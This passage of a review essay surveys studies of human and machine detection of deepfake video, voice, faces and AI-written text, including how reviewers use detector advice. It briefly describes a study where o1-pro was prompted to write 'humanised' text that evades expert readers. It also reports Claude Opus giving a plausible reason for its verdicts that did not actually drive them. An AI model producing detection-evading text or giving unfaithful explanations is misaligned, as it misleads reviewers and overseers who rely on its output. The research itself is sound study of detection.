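| Hashmi and colleagues, Deepfake Detection Challenge, first attempt | 47% | 28% | 0.5 | +0.3 |
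| Soprano and colleagues, AV-Deepfake1M | 45% | 23% | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Soprano and colleagues, Trusted Media Challenge | 63% | 23% | 1.1 | +0.2 |
| Chen and Goh, public figures | 72% | 21% | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| Mai and colleagues, voices | 73% | 32% | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Only the listeners in the voice test showed no bias towards judging items genuine. Mai and colleagues suspect that telling participants to expect fakes made them more sceptical of genuine clips. But participants in the other tests also knew they were looking for fakes, so that knowledge alone cannot explain the difference.

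The tendency to judge items genuine is sensible outside the laboratory, where most of what people see and hear is genuine, but it lowers accuracy in a test where half the items are fake. It also means that human reviewers tend to let fakes through much more often than they reject genuine items. An organisation that adds a person to catch the fakes its detector misses is therefore relying on that person for the task unaided people do worst.

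The University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces* reports that people judged AI-generated White faces to be human more often than they did photographs of real people, an effect psychologists call AI hyperrealism. This did not happen with faces of people of colour, which the researchers attribute to generators having trained mostly on White faces. Generated faces tend to be unusually typical and symmetrical, and people apparently take those qualities as signs of a real person.

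### Viewers without a warning

Nearly all of these participants knew that some items would be fake. In *Diverse Misinformation*, Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) tested people who did not know this. They told 2,016 Americans that the survey was about communication styles and showed each two ten-second clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. They waited until after the clips to explain what deepfakes are and ask whether the people shown were real.

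Viewers were 51% accurate. According to the published counts, they labelled about 28% of the fakes and about 27% of the genuine clips as fake. White viewers did slightly better than chance on people they took to be white and slightly worse than chance on people of colour, while viewers of colour did better than white viewers on people of colour.

Lovato and colleagues compare their 51% with the 66% that Groh and colleagues measured among people who were looking for fakes. The warning probably accounts for some of the 15-point difference, but no one randomly assigned people to be warned or not. Lovato's viewers also had to answer from memory, after rating each speaker's tone and likability. The warned figures are the better guide to human review, because someone employed to check a detector's results knows to look for fakes. The unwarned figures apply to people who aren't looking for them,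 such as a bank clerk on a video call or a reader scrolling through the news.

### Averaging a crowd

If people's errors are mostly random, averaging their answers cancels many of them. Mai and colleagues averaged all the judgments of each voice clip, weighting each answer by the listener's confidence. Individual listeners rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip about 74% of the time. With the averaged judgments, the figure rose to about 95%, close to the perfect score of the detector trained on the same speakers.

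Majority voting worked much less well on videos. Soprano and colleagues had ten workers judge each video and took the majority's answer, counting ties as "authentic". False alarms fell from 22.5% of individual judgments of genuine videos to 1 of the 12 genuine videos in each collection. But the share of fakes missed rose from 55% to 72% in AV-Deepfake1M and from 37% to 44% in the Trusted Media Challenge. Because three-quarters of the videos were fake, accuracy on AV-Deepfake1M fell from about 53% to 44%.

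The two findings are compatible. If 45% of viewers flag a fake, a majority vote will miss it, however large the crowd. The fake may still stand out from genuine videos if only 20% of viewers flag those. The measure that Mai and colleagues used would count that difference in the crowd's favour because it has no fixed cut-off. A majority vote sets the cut-off at half, which is too high for people who lean towards "real". An organisation could act on, say, four flags out of ten and accept more false alarms, but no cut-off will help if a fake looks as authentic to the crowd as a genuine video does. Soprano and colleagues tried a related approach, giving more weight to reliable workers. This caught more fakes in both collections and raised more false alarms, though the overall differences from majority voting were not statistically significant.

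### Confidence

Unaided people are not good at knowing when to doubt their own judgment. A reviewer who does know can defer to the detector on those items and overrule it on others.

Hashmi and colleagues asked participants for one overall confidence rating per collection, after they had judged all its clips twice. Average confidence was 77.6% on FakeAVCeleb, where accuracy was 65.6%, and 76.7% on the Deepfake Detection Challenge, where accuracy was 63.8%. On average, people overestimated their accuracy by 12 to 13 points. More confident people were somewhat more accurate on FakeAVCeleb (a correlation of 0.36), but there was no clear relationship on the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The ratings don't measure whether people know which of their answers are weak, which is what matters for overrides.

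Chen and Goh asked participants to rate their confidence on a five-point scale after every video. Participants were right on 79% of genuine clips and 72% of deepfakes, but their average confidence was almost the same, at 3.57 and 3.56. Their confidence matched their accuracy less closely on deepfakes, with an average gap of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for genuine clips.

People who are exceptionally good at recognising faces are only slightly better than others at spotting AI-generated ones. Researchers at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University (ANU) tested 36 of these "super-recognisers" and 89 other people, according to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*. PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* reports that the super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the other participants 50.7%. The difference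 in their confidence may be more useful, because super-recognisers were more likely to be right when they felt sure, while the others' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also report that students were less confident about fakes than about real items. These confidence figures are better read as a second measure of accuracy than as a sign that students were aware of their own limits. Confidence was derived from the same ratings that measured accuracy, with the scale reversed for fakes, so a student who was certain that a fake was real would receive a very low confidence score.

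### Feedback and training

Hashmi and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each judgment, then showed them the same 40 clips in a new order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on FakeAVCeleb and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Participants missed fewer fakes the second time and raised about as many false alarms as before, so they had not simply become more inclined to answer "fake".

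About a third of participants' second judgments were wrong, even though they had already seen the answers. They corrected 44% of their earlier errors on the first collection and 51% on the second, but they also abandoned 18% and 20% of their correct answers. Memory of particular clips could explain the whole gain. The experiment did not include new videos, so it cannot show that anyone learned a skill that would work on unfamiliar clips.

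Showing people examples beforehand helps only a little. Mai and colleagues played five fake clips to half of their listeners, which raised a confidence-weighted accuracy score by 3.8 points. They also cite earlier attempts to train people to spot fake faces, which helped people catch more fakes but also made them reject more genuine photographs. Showing that training works therefore requires measuring both how often people catch fakes and how often they reject genuine material.

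Two recent studies of faces had more encouraging results. Researchers at four British universities found that five minutes of training improved detection among 664 participants, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025). At ANU, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, directed people's attention to overall impressions of a face instead of the usual flaws, such as odd earrings and extra fingers. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, according to ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, so the training in effect teaches people to distrust qualities that otherwise make generated faces seem real.

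In *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, Macdonald (2026) reports that the training nearly doubled people's accuracy at spotting AI faces. According to The Nightly's *Can you spot an AI deepfake?*, all participants improved, and the best could spot a fake almost every time. The effect was much larger than that of earlier training. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada replicated the result, which makes a fluke unlikely.

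It is less clear how much the training would help a working reviewer. ANU's example faces come from StyleGAN3, which the British team also used. People who learn that AI faces are too regular may do worse when a generator produces more irregular ones, or when a fraudster picks the least perfect face from a batch. ANU argued against teaching people to find visible flaws because fraudsters can avoid pictures that have them, and fraudsters could avoid excessive symmetry in the same way. It is also not known how long the benefit lasts. Dawel told The Nightly that the team was still working on making the training shorter and its benefits longer-lasting.

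### What laboratory tests leave out

Experimenters usually make about half the items fake, and Soprano and colleagues made three-quarters fake. Fakes are rarer in most real queues, and people's error rates probably change when fakes are rare. People who find that nearly everything is genuine may well flag less, which would reduce false alarms but let more fakes through. A balanced test cannot measure how large this effect would be.

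Most tests also remove context. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed participants strangers, and Mai and colleagues played isolated sentences from unfamiliar speakers. The journalists who authenticated Netanyahu's café video relied on evidence from outside the clip, but participants in these tests had no such evidence. The tests may therefore understate how well people would do with time and a search engine.

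In one part of the voice experiment, Mai and colleagues gave some listeners a genuine and a fake version of the same sentence, and 86% of their choices were correct. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one, but the scores of people who heard single clips imply that this advantage alone would raise accuracy to only about 75% to 78%. The rest of the improvement presumably came from hearing the same words in the real voice. A reviewer will rarely have a matching recording, though one who knows the speaker may have other recordings to compare.

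The fakes in published tests are often years old. The 2026 Florida paper took its material from StyleGAN2 and the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which both date from 2020, and Mai and colleagues acknowledged that their voice generator was already behind the state of the art in 2023. Soprano and colleagues found that workers missed 55% of the fakes from a 2024 collection and 37% of those from a 2022 collection. Better generation may partly explain the difference, but the newer clips were also much shorter, with a median length of 7 seconds compared with 56 for the older ones.

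Newer fakes make people's scores out of date, and detectors can also fail badly on material unlike their training data, as they did with unfamiliar voices. A new generator could therefore either widen a detector's lead over its reviewer or reverse it.

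## Tests with synthetic text, with and without machine advice

Some people identify AI-written text almost without error, while most do little better than guess, so how much a reviewer can add to a text detector depends heavily on who the reviewer is. The gap is smaller with faces, where even exceptional recognisers beat everyone else by only a few points.

Early experiments mostly tested ordinary readers. Clark and colleagues (2021) showed people stories, news articles and recipes, some written by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* reports that readers were right 58% of the time when the AI texts came from GPT-2 and 50% when they came from its successor, GPT-3. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) also found that people could not reliably tell the difference. *LLM or Human?* (2026) explains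 that their readers relied on plausible but misleading cues, such as personal pronouns, which they took as a sign of a human author.

Ordinary readers don't seem to have improved since. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated AI and human news text almost identically, and text from small, freely available models fooled them as well as text from GPT-4o did. Accuracy fell after about 30 items, when participants increasingly answered "fake". That decline would matter to anyone who reviews text all day, but participants averaged about two judgments each, so few can have reached 30.

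### Readers who write with chatbots

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports on readers who do far better. The researchers hired nine native English speakers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and paid them $2 per article. Readers labelled each article "human" or "AI", highlighted the telling passages, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their choice in a paragraph. They never learned which answers they had got wrong. The human articles were non-fiction pieces of under 1,000 words from eight American publications. A language model wrote a counterpart to each, with the same title and subtitle and a similar length.

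Russell and colleagues began with five readers of mixed backgrounds. Four seldom or never used language models for writing. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost always right, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar habits, who did about as well on the same 60 articles.

The four readers without this experience caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 53% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1. The five frequent users caught 93% and wrongly flagged 3%, a d′ of about 3.3. Average confidence was similar, at 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, so an employer could not have identified the better readers by their confidence.

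The frequent users, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, then judged four more sets of 60 articles, half of them AI-written. In one set, the AI articles had gone through an extra round of paraphrasing. For another, the researchers collected the experts' clues in a guidebook and told o1-pro, then a new OpenAI reasoning model, to write "humanised" articles that would get past a reader who used the guidebook. The table gives the share of AI articles caught in each set and the false-alarm rate over all five sets.

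| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Average single expert | 93% | 94% | 95% | 79% | 74% | 5.6% |
| Pangram (commercial detector) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero (commercial detector) | 100% | 97% | 100% | 77% | 47% | 0.7% |
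| Binoculars (open-source detector) | 100% | 93% | 60% | 73% | 7% | 1.3% |

The experts' majority vote was wrong on only 1 of the 300 articles. Most experts caught the typical AI article, and they looked for different things. One noticed the names (an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles), while another looked for quotations that no one would say aloud. By contrast, voting made the crowd's judgments of AV-Deepfake1M videos worse, because most viewers missed the typical fake.

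One expert accounts for most of the drop on o1-pro. This expert caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17% of o1-pro's and none of the humanised ones. They had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. An organisation that hired this person because of the earlier results would have had no warning of the drop.

Experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They knew which words AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true, and took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which caused many false alarms.

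Russell and colleagues did not show their experts a detector's verdict, so nobody knows how the experts would have used one, but the override condition gives some idea of what they would need to do. Over all 300 articles, the average expert was right 91% of the time and Pangram 98%. To improve on Pangram, the expert would have to resist wrong verdicts about 5 times as often as right ones. A reader who was right 52% of the time, like the inexperienced group, would have to do so about 45 times as often. On the humanised articles, the average expert was right 83% of the time and GPTZero 72%, so the expert would improve on GPTZero even without being selective. The vote of five did better than any detector, but at roughly $14 an article, it is too expensive for most queues.

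Nine readers are too few to show how common this skill is. The experts also used language models for work such as editing and copywriting, so skill with prose may explain part of their success. There is other evidence that experience with the models helps. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship* cites work by Silva and colleagues in which members of journal editorial boards struggled to recognise AI-written papers but did better if they had used language models. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, asked 254 Czech speakers to pick the human text from pairs, giving only some of them immediate feedback. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, cite that experiment and the one by Russell and colleagues as evidence that people can learn to detect AI text.

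### Newer models

All the machine-written text that the experts judged came from 2024 models. Readers who have learned which words one generation of models uses often may find fewer clues in text from the next, so the experts' scores may not hold for 2026 models.

Professionals have done poorly in recent tests, although they were chosen for their knowledge of a subject, not for their use of chatbots. In *Confidence without consensus?* (October 2026), reviewers could not reliably tell AI-written urology abstracts from human ones, and they judged Claude's abstracts to be human nearly as often as the genuine ones. Neither a reviewer's confidence nor agreement between reviewers indicated accuracy, so a majority vote would probably not have helped. Abstracts also give reviewers much less text to judge than full articles do.

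Machines have improved a great deal over the same period. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o their experts' guidebook and asked it to reason through each article, it caught 78% of the AI articles, but only 3% of the humanised ones, and flagged 11% of the human ones. The same three researchers were part of the team behind Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, who gave newer models a simple prompt and no guidebook. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, as did the latest version of Pangram. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Carbon flagged one and Pangram none. (One member of the team works for Pangram.)

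If those rates held in practice, about 99% of Carbon's flags would be correct even in a queue where only 1 text in 100 was AI-written. A reviewer who overruled a flag would then almost always be wrong. But the rates may not hold everywhere. On recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, frontier models flagged between 0.5% and 5%. Some of those flags may have been correct, since no one could verify who wrote the articles.

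### Advice from ChatGPT, other students and linguists

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, last revised February 2026) measured how people use advice about how much of a text a person wrote. Eighty-seven students at the University of Osaka each read 30 short Japanese news articles. People had written ten of them, GPT-2 had written ten, and the other ten began with human text and ended with GPT-2's. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT (running GPT-4) or another student, and then gave a second estimate.

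Fu and Hanaki measured how far the advice moved people with a standard formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Someone who answers 20, is advised 80 and changes to 50 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.59 and other students' advice a weight of 0.33.

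Accuracy was 100% minus the estimate's error in percentage points. Answering 50 every time would have scored about 60%.

| Source of advice | First estimate | Advice itself | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.3% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| Other students | 71.3% | 71.9% | 72.7% |

For both sources of advice, the final estimates were on average slightly more accurate than either the first estimates or the advice. Improving on both takes little skill when the answer is a number. If the true value is 50 and two people answer 20 and 90, the midpoint of 55 is closer than either answer. A yes-or-no verdict has no midpoint, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who must accept or reject a flag.

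The larger gain with ChatGPT probably came partly from the weight participants gave its advice, which was nearly twice the weight given to advice from other students. Two equally accurate estimates are usually best combined by giving each about half the weight, and students who heard from other students gave the advice less than that. Fu and Hanaki attribute the larger gain to the higher quality of ChatGPT's advice, but that advice was only 0.2 points more accurate on average than the students' advice.

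Relying on advice helped only when the advice was good. Each additional point of accuracy in the advice raised final accuracy by about 0.55 points overall, and by about 0.72 points when the advice came from ChatGPT. Poor advice from ChatGPT was less likely than a student's to improve the answer.

In 2025 Fu and Hanaki recruited 133 more students and added advice from academic linguists. The new participants gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.55, ChatGPT's 0.51 and earlier students' 0.32. The linguists' advice was less accurate than ChatGPT's, at 69% against 72%, though the linguists, unlike the students, were not paid according to their answers.

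These results may understate how good ChatGPT's advice could be, because the prompt asked it how "real" each news item was, not how much of it a person had written. People may also learn more from talking to each other than from seeing a number. Fu and Hanaki cite Uchendu and colleagues (2023), who found that both experts and non-experts detected AI text better after group discussion than alone.

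### Scores shown to teachers and editors

A teacher who pastes an essay into a detector often gets a percentage and no explanation. According to Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, a score of "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, the share of the text that resembles AI writing, or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability. Teachers can't judge how much weight to give the score without knowing which of these it is.

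False flags have led to misconduct cases at universities, but it is hard to find experiments that show teachers, editors or peer reviewers a detector's score and count the false accusations. It is therefore unclear how strongly a score pulls their judgment towards it, an effect called anchoring.

Experiments on two related tasks found that people made different mistakes with AI judgments. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful after seeing the verdicts of a model that was right 90% of the time. They scored only 76%, because they overruled many correct verdicts. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes a randomised experiment in which 1,300 teachers reviewed schoolwork with deliberately wrong grades. They were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand if it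 was labelled as coming from AI rather than from another teacher, and the resulting unfairness was 22% larger. A teacher looking at a detector's score could plausibly make either mistake.

The value of a sceptical teacher also depends on the detector. In 2023, as Schnell recounts, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. Suppose a teacher accuses a student only when both the detector and their own reading suggest AI. If the teacher is no better at spotting AI text than the inexperienced group in the Upwork experiment, and teacher and detector err independently, false accusations would fall from 61% of honest students to about 32%. With a detector as good as the current Pangram, the same rule would reduce the share of AI-written essays caught from 97%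 to about 55%. It would also prevent almost no false accusations, because there would be few to prevent, provided that Pangram's low false-alarm rate holds for that teacher's students.

### Detectors that show evidence

Some developers hope reviewers will notice a detector's mistakes if they can see its evidence. An early tool, GLTR (2019), showed readers how predictable each word was to a language model. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) reports that GLTR became less effective as models improved.

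*ExaGPT* (Koike, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evidence helps people tell a detector's right verdicts from its wrong ones. The detector, also called ExaGPT, compares each phrase with a store of human and AI writing and displays the closest matches. Four people who work or study in language technology saw 96 verdicts from each of four detectors, including ExaGPT, with the evidence for each verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong. The participants correctly judged whether a verdict was right 61.5% of the time with ExaGPT and between 47.9% and 57.3% of the time with the other detectors. With only 96 verdicts per detector, only ExaGPT's result is clearly better than guessing, and the margin is small.

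That would not be good enough for final-say review. If reviewers recognised right and wrong verdicts equally well and reversed every verdict they thought was wrong, their final accuracy would be 61.5% however good the detector was. Reviewers who knew that the detector was usually right would presumably reverse fewer verdicts. The people in this experiment could not benefit from such knowledge, because the experiment was designed so that half of the verdicts they saw were wrong.

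People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, compared three methods of showing which words influenced a detector, then asked users to predict the detector's verdicts on other documents. Users rated LIME the most useful, but their predictions got worse after they saw its explanations. They did best with SHAP, whose explanations look much like LIME's on screen, though none of the methods improved predictions by a statistically significant amount.

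Newer detectors give their reasons in sentences. Creo and Ranganath's detector, TELL, marks passages and explains why each suggests a person or an AI. In one text, it pointed out a contradiction about which of two computers was the server. Five language models compared its explanations with comments by the experts from the Upwork experiment and rated TELL's better 72% of the time. Creo and Ranganath did not have the budget to test whether the explanations help people make better decisions, and they warn that an explanation can anchor people to a wrong verdict.

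A persuasive explanation may not be the real basis for a verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before chatbots existed. Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, and Opus's verdicts changed no more often than when the researchers ran the same prompt twice. The argument was most misleading on texts in which AI had written or reworked the prose but the ideas were a person's. Opus was right about the prose of such texts 80% of the time overall, but only 35% when it gave this reason. A reviewer could treat the argument as a warning sign only after seeing figures like these.

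### Texts by both a person and an AI

Suppose a student drafts an essay and asks a chatbot to polish it. A detector flags the essay as AI-written, and the teacher overrules the flag. Whether the override helps or harms depends on what "AI-written" means. Desai and colleagues ask separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose, so under their scheme the detector is right about the prose and the teacher about the ideas.

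Even for prose, there is no agreed threshold for how much machine editing makes a text count as AI-written. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, including some in which the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing. The same document can have different correct labels under the two definitions, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on texts with human ideas and AI prose. The leading models identified the prose correctly in 77% to 81% of these texts, compared with about 96% or more of other texts.

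Detectors also do worse on text that mixes human and AI writing. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detectors on Chinese texts and measured the chance that a detector rates a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one. That chance was on average 12% lower when people and models had shared the work in various ways than when a model had continued a short human opening. For one detector, it fell from 98% to 67% when a model had only lightly reworded a person's text.

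Some detectors have a "mixed" label for text that seems partly human and partly AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays written before ChatGPT's release. With GPTZero, false alarms were about ten times as common when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts counted as flags. A reviewer has more errors to correct among these uncertain verdicts, but may be unable to spot them. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked five healthcare educators to sort article introductions into five grades, from fully human to fully AI. They chose the right grade 19% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

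People will also answer when there is no right answer. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 251 judges which of two opinion pieces a person had written, without telling them that both writers had used a chatbot. Most of the writers had pasted in the chatbot's text almost word for word. Judges chose the piece by a writer who had been warned about AI detection 54% of the time. This preference may be due to chance, because the judgments covered only 41 texts by 21 writers.

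Fu and Hanaki asked for a percentage, which avoids a forced choice between "human" and "AI". Their mixed articles switched from human to machine text at a single point, so they could calculate the true percentage by counting characters. Counting characters can't show how much a person wrote if a chatbot has reworded every sentence of their draft.

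## Experiments in which people see a deepfake detector's verdict

The 66% reviewer and the 80% detector in the worked examples above come from the best-known experiment on advice about deepfakes. Groh and colleagues recruited 304 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and nearly all of them watched 20 videos. The main results concern 50 ten-second clips, half of them fake, drawn at random from the test set of the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

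Participants in the slider experiment described earlier knew that half the clips were fake. Before revising their answers, they saw a probability from the model that had won the challenge.

Participants were right 66% of the time before seeing the detector's prediction and 73% afterwards. The detector alone was right on 40 of the 50 clips, or 80%. Its advice therefore made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the detector alone. In every 100 judgments, participants overrode correct predictions about 7 more times than they overrode wrong ones.

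People spent a median of 22 seconds on their first answer and 3 seconds on reconsidering it. They moved the slider in 24% of trials and changed sides in 12%. If 12 changes in every 100 trials produced a net gain of 7 correct answers, about 9 or 10 of them corrected an error and 2 or 3 introduced one. People changed too few answers to match the detector's accuracy.

After seeing the detector's prediction, people's accuracy rose by an average of 10.4 percentage points on the 40 clips it got right and fell by 2.7 points on the other 10. The loss is small partly because most of those 10 predictions were undecided rather than wrong. The published rates imply that the detector scored seven of the clips at about fifty-fifty, which Groh and colleagues counted as errors, and that it rated three fakes as real and never rated a genuine clip as fake. If the fifty-fifty scores had been settled by coin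 toss, the detector would have averaged about 87%, further above the reviewers' 73%.

Accuracy fell much more when the detector was confidently wrong. Participants also saw two deepfakes outside the set of 50 clips, one of Kim Jong-un and one of Vladimir Putin. The detector gave the Kim clip a 2% probability of being a deepfake and the Putin clip 8%. After people saw these figures, their accuracy fell from 56% to 34% on Kim and from 70% to 55% on Putin. Groh and colleagues suggest that the detector failed because it was trained on face swaps, whereas these clips had altered lip movements. Viewers could also consider whether either leader would speak English or say such a thing, but many still abandoned a correct answer. Two clips are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

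A detector's advice may also help offset the effect of anger on a reviewer's accuracy. Groh and colleagues tried to make some participants angry beforehand, and these participants were 5.2 points less accurate than the others on genuine clips. But they were also more likely to switch to the right answer on those clips after seeing the prediction. Both differences are only just statistically significant.

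### Why the crowd beat the detector

Groh and colleagues also report that people with access to the model's predictions were more accurate than either people or the model alone. This result refers to the average of many people's answers, which the researchers compared with the detector using ROC curves, so it does not contradict the 73% and 80% figures.

Suppose a judge gives every video a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Lowering the cut-off for calling a video fake from 90 to 10 will catch many more fakes but also raise many more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and a perfect judge's curve passes through the top left corner, where the detection rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero. The voice experiments used the area under the curve (AUC),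 which is the chance that a judge rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item.

The detector's AUC was 0.957. Groh and colleagues averaged the recruited participants' first answers for each clip and got an AUC of 0.936. With 25 fakes and 25 genuine clips, there are only 625 fake-genuine pairs to compare, so the two scores differ by about 13 pairs. Averaging the revised answers gave a better ROC curve than either the detector or the first answers.

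This can happen even though the typical reviewer did worse than the detector. Averaging the crowd's first answers gave the correct answer on 76% of clips, 10 points above the typical individual. The revised answers also reflect some of the detector's evidence, so averaging them combines two good sources of judgment with different weaknesses. The crowd was right on eight clips that the detector got wrong or left undecided. There were only two clips on which neither was right, so anyone who always knew which to believe would have scored 48 out of 50.

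An organisation would need dozens of viewers per video to repeat the crowd's result. In ordinary final-say review, one person decides, so the relevant figure is 73%.

### The same detector on harder videos

The winning model correctly classified 80% of the 50 sampled clips but only 65% of the 4,000 in the full test set. (Berger and colleagues note in their reanalysis that it scored 78% on 54 clips, including those of the two leaders.) Whether reviewers raise or lower accuracy may therefore depend on which videos the researchers sampled.

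As a rough projection, suppose people again start at 66% accuracy, gain 10.4 points on videos the detector gets right and lose 2.7 points on the rest. With a detector that is right 65% of the time, they would finish at about 72%, which is 7 points above the detector instead of 7 below. They would match the detector if it were right about 73% of the time, close to the 70% calculated earlier from how other people take advice.

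The projection may overestimate reviewers' accuracy. If every wrong prediction reduced accuracy as much as those for Kim and Putin did, people would be about 66% accurate after seeing the detector's predictions, roughly the same as the detector. The sample may also have been easier than the full set for people as well as for the detector, in which case people would be less than 66% accurate on the full set before seeing the predictions.

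Accuracy also depended on the kind of video. When a clip showed two people instead of one, the detector's accuracy on genuine videos was 21.8 points lower, while people did slightly better. On 14 grainy, blurry or dark clips, the detector was right on 10 and the recruited crowd on 8. By contrast, the more recent *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) found that people clearly outperformed current detectors on poor footage. Groh and colleagues suggest telling reviewers which kinds of video the detector handles poorly, but did not test this.

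### Faces and detectors of different quality

In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) varied the detector's accuracy. More than 1,500 people each judged 18 faces unaided and then 18 new ones with some form of help. Two-thirds of the faces were synthetic, made by six generative adversarial networks (GANs), the usual method for making fake faces before current image generators. Participants also had to mark the parts of each face that had influenced them.

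Unaided, people were right about 56% of the time. The researchers tested two real detectors. A conventional one was 50% accurate, and another, trained to focus on the regions that people look at, was 60% accurate. People who saw these detectors' verdicts were right 59% and 61% of the time, respectively. Heat maps of the regions a detector had focused on did not help, with or without its verdict.

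Boyd and colleagues then made up verdicts that were right 90% of the time and presented them as an AI's. Fifty people who saw these verdicts scored 63%, and another 50 who were also truthfully told that the AI was 90% accurate scored 65%. Both groups would have scored 90% by copying every verdict. They would have scored 67% by answering "synthetic" every time, though they had no way of knowing that most of the faces were fake.

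The 2-point benefit of knowing the AI's accuracy could be due to chance with groups of this size. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, an experiment in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, found no advantage in revealing the AI's accuracy. In that experiment too, people working with the AI did no better overall than the AI alone.

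Another group of 50 saw verdicts that were right only 10% of the time, and still scored 57%. They agreed with this AI on 48% of faces, compared with 63% for the AI that was right 90% of the time. Boyd and colleagues conclude that people can sense an AI's quality without being told. But about 10 of the 15 points of difference would appear even if people ignored the verdicts, because people who were right 56% of the time would agree with a 90% accurate detector on about 55% of faces and with a 10% accurate one on about 45%. People did give the better AI somewhat more weight, but far less than its accuracy justified.

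### Phone calls

Voice-cloning software reproduces unusual speech poorly. In *PITCH* (2024), Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues use this weakness to check whether a caller's voice is cloned. The person taking the call asks the caller to whisper a sentence, say it with a hand cupped over the mouth, or say it while music plays. A detector then checks the audio for signs that cloning software has garbled it.

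In a test of the detector as an adviser, 91 people listened to recordings, half of them fake. They judged each recording and gave their confidence, saw the detector's verdict, and could then change their answer. They knew the detector was 87.7% accurate. Their own accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.4% after they saw its verdicts.

In the published counts, the listener was initially wrong and the detector right in 1,720 cases, and listeners switched to the right answer in 781 of them (45%). In another 726 cases the listener was initially right and the detector wrong, and listeners switched to the wrong answer in 216 (30%). Listeners therefore overrode the detector 939 times when it was right and 510 times when it was wrong, which made them less accurate than the detector alone. To match it, they would have had to reject its wrong verdicts at about 2.4 times the rate at which they rejected its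 right ones, but they did so at only 1.3 times the rate. Giving a reason for the verdict made no clear difference to how often listeners corrected a mistake.

Those counts also imply that the detector was right in about 84.5% of the listeners' trials, not 87.7%. The trials included both ordinary speech and the ten awkward speaking tasks, which may explain the difference. Adding reviewers lowered accuracy by about 5 points from the lower figure, or 8 from the higher one.

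The detector's advice raised listeners' accuracy on ordinary speech and on each of the ten tasks. The gain was largest on ordinary speech, where accuracy rose from 52%, close to guessing, to 67%. Accuracy rose by only half a percentage point on sentences spoken over song lyrics, where listeners were already right 90% of the time.

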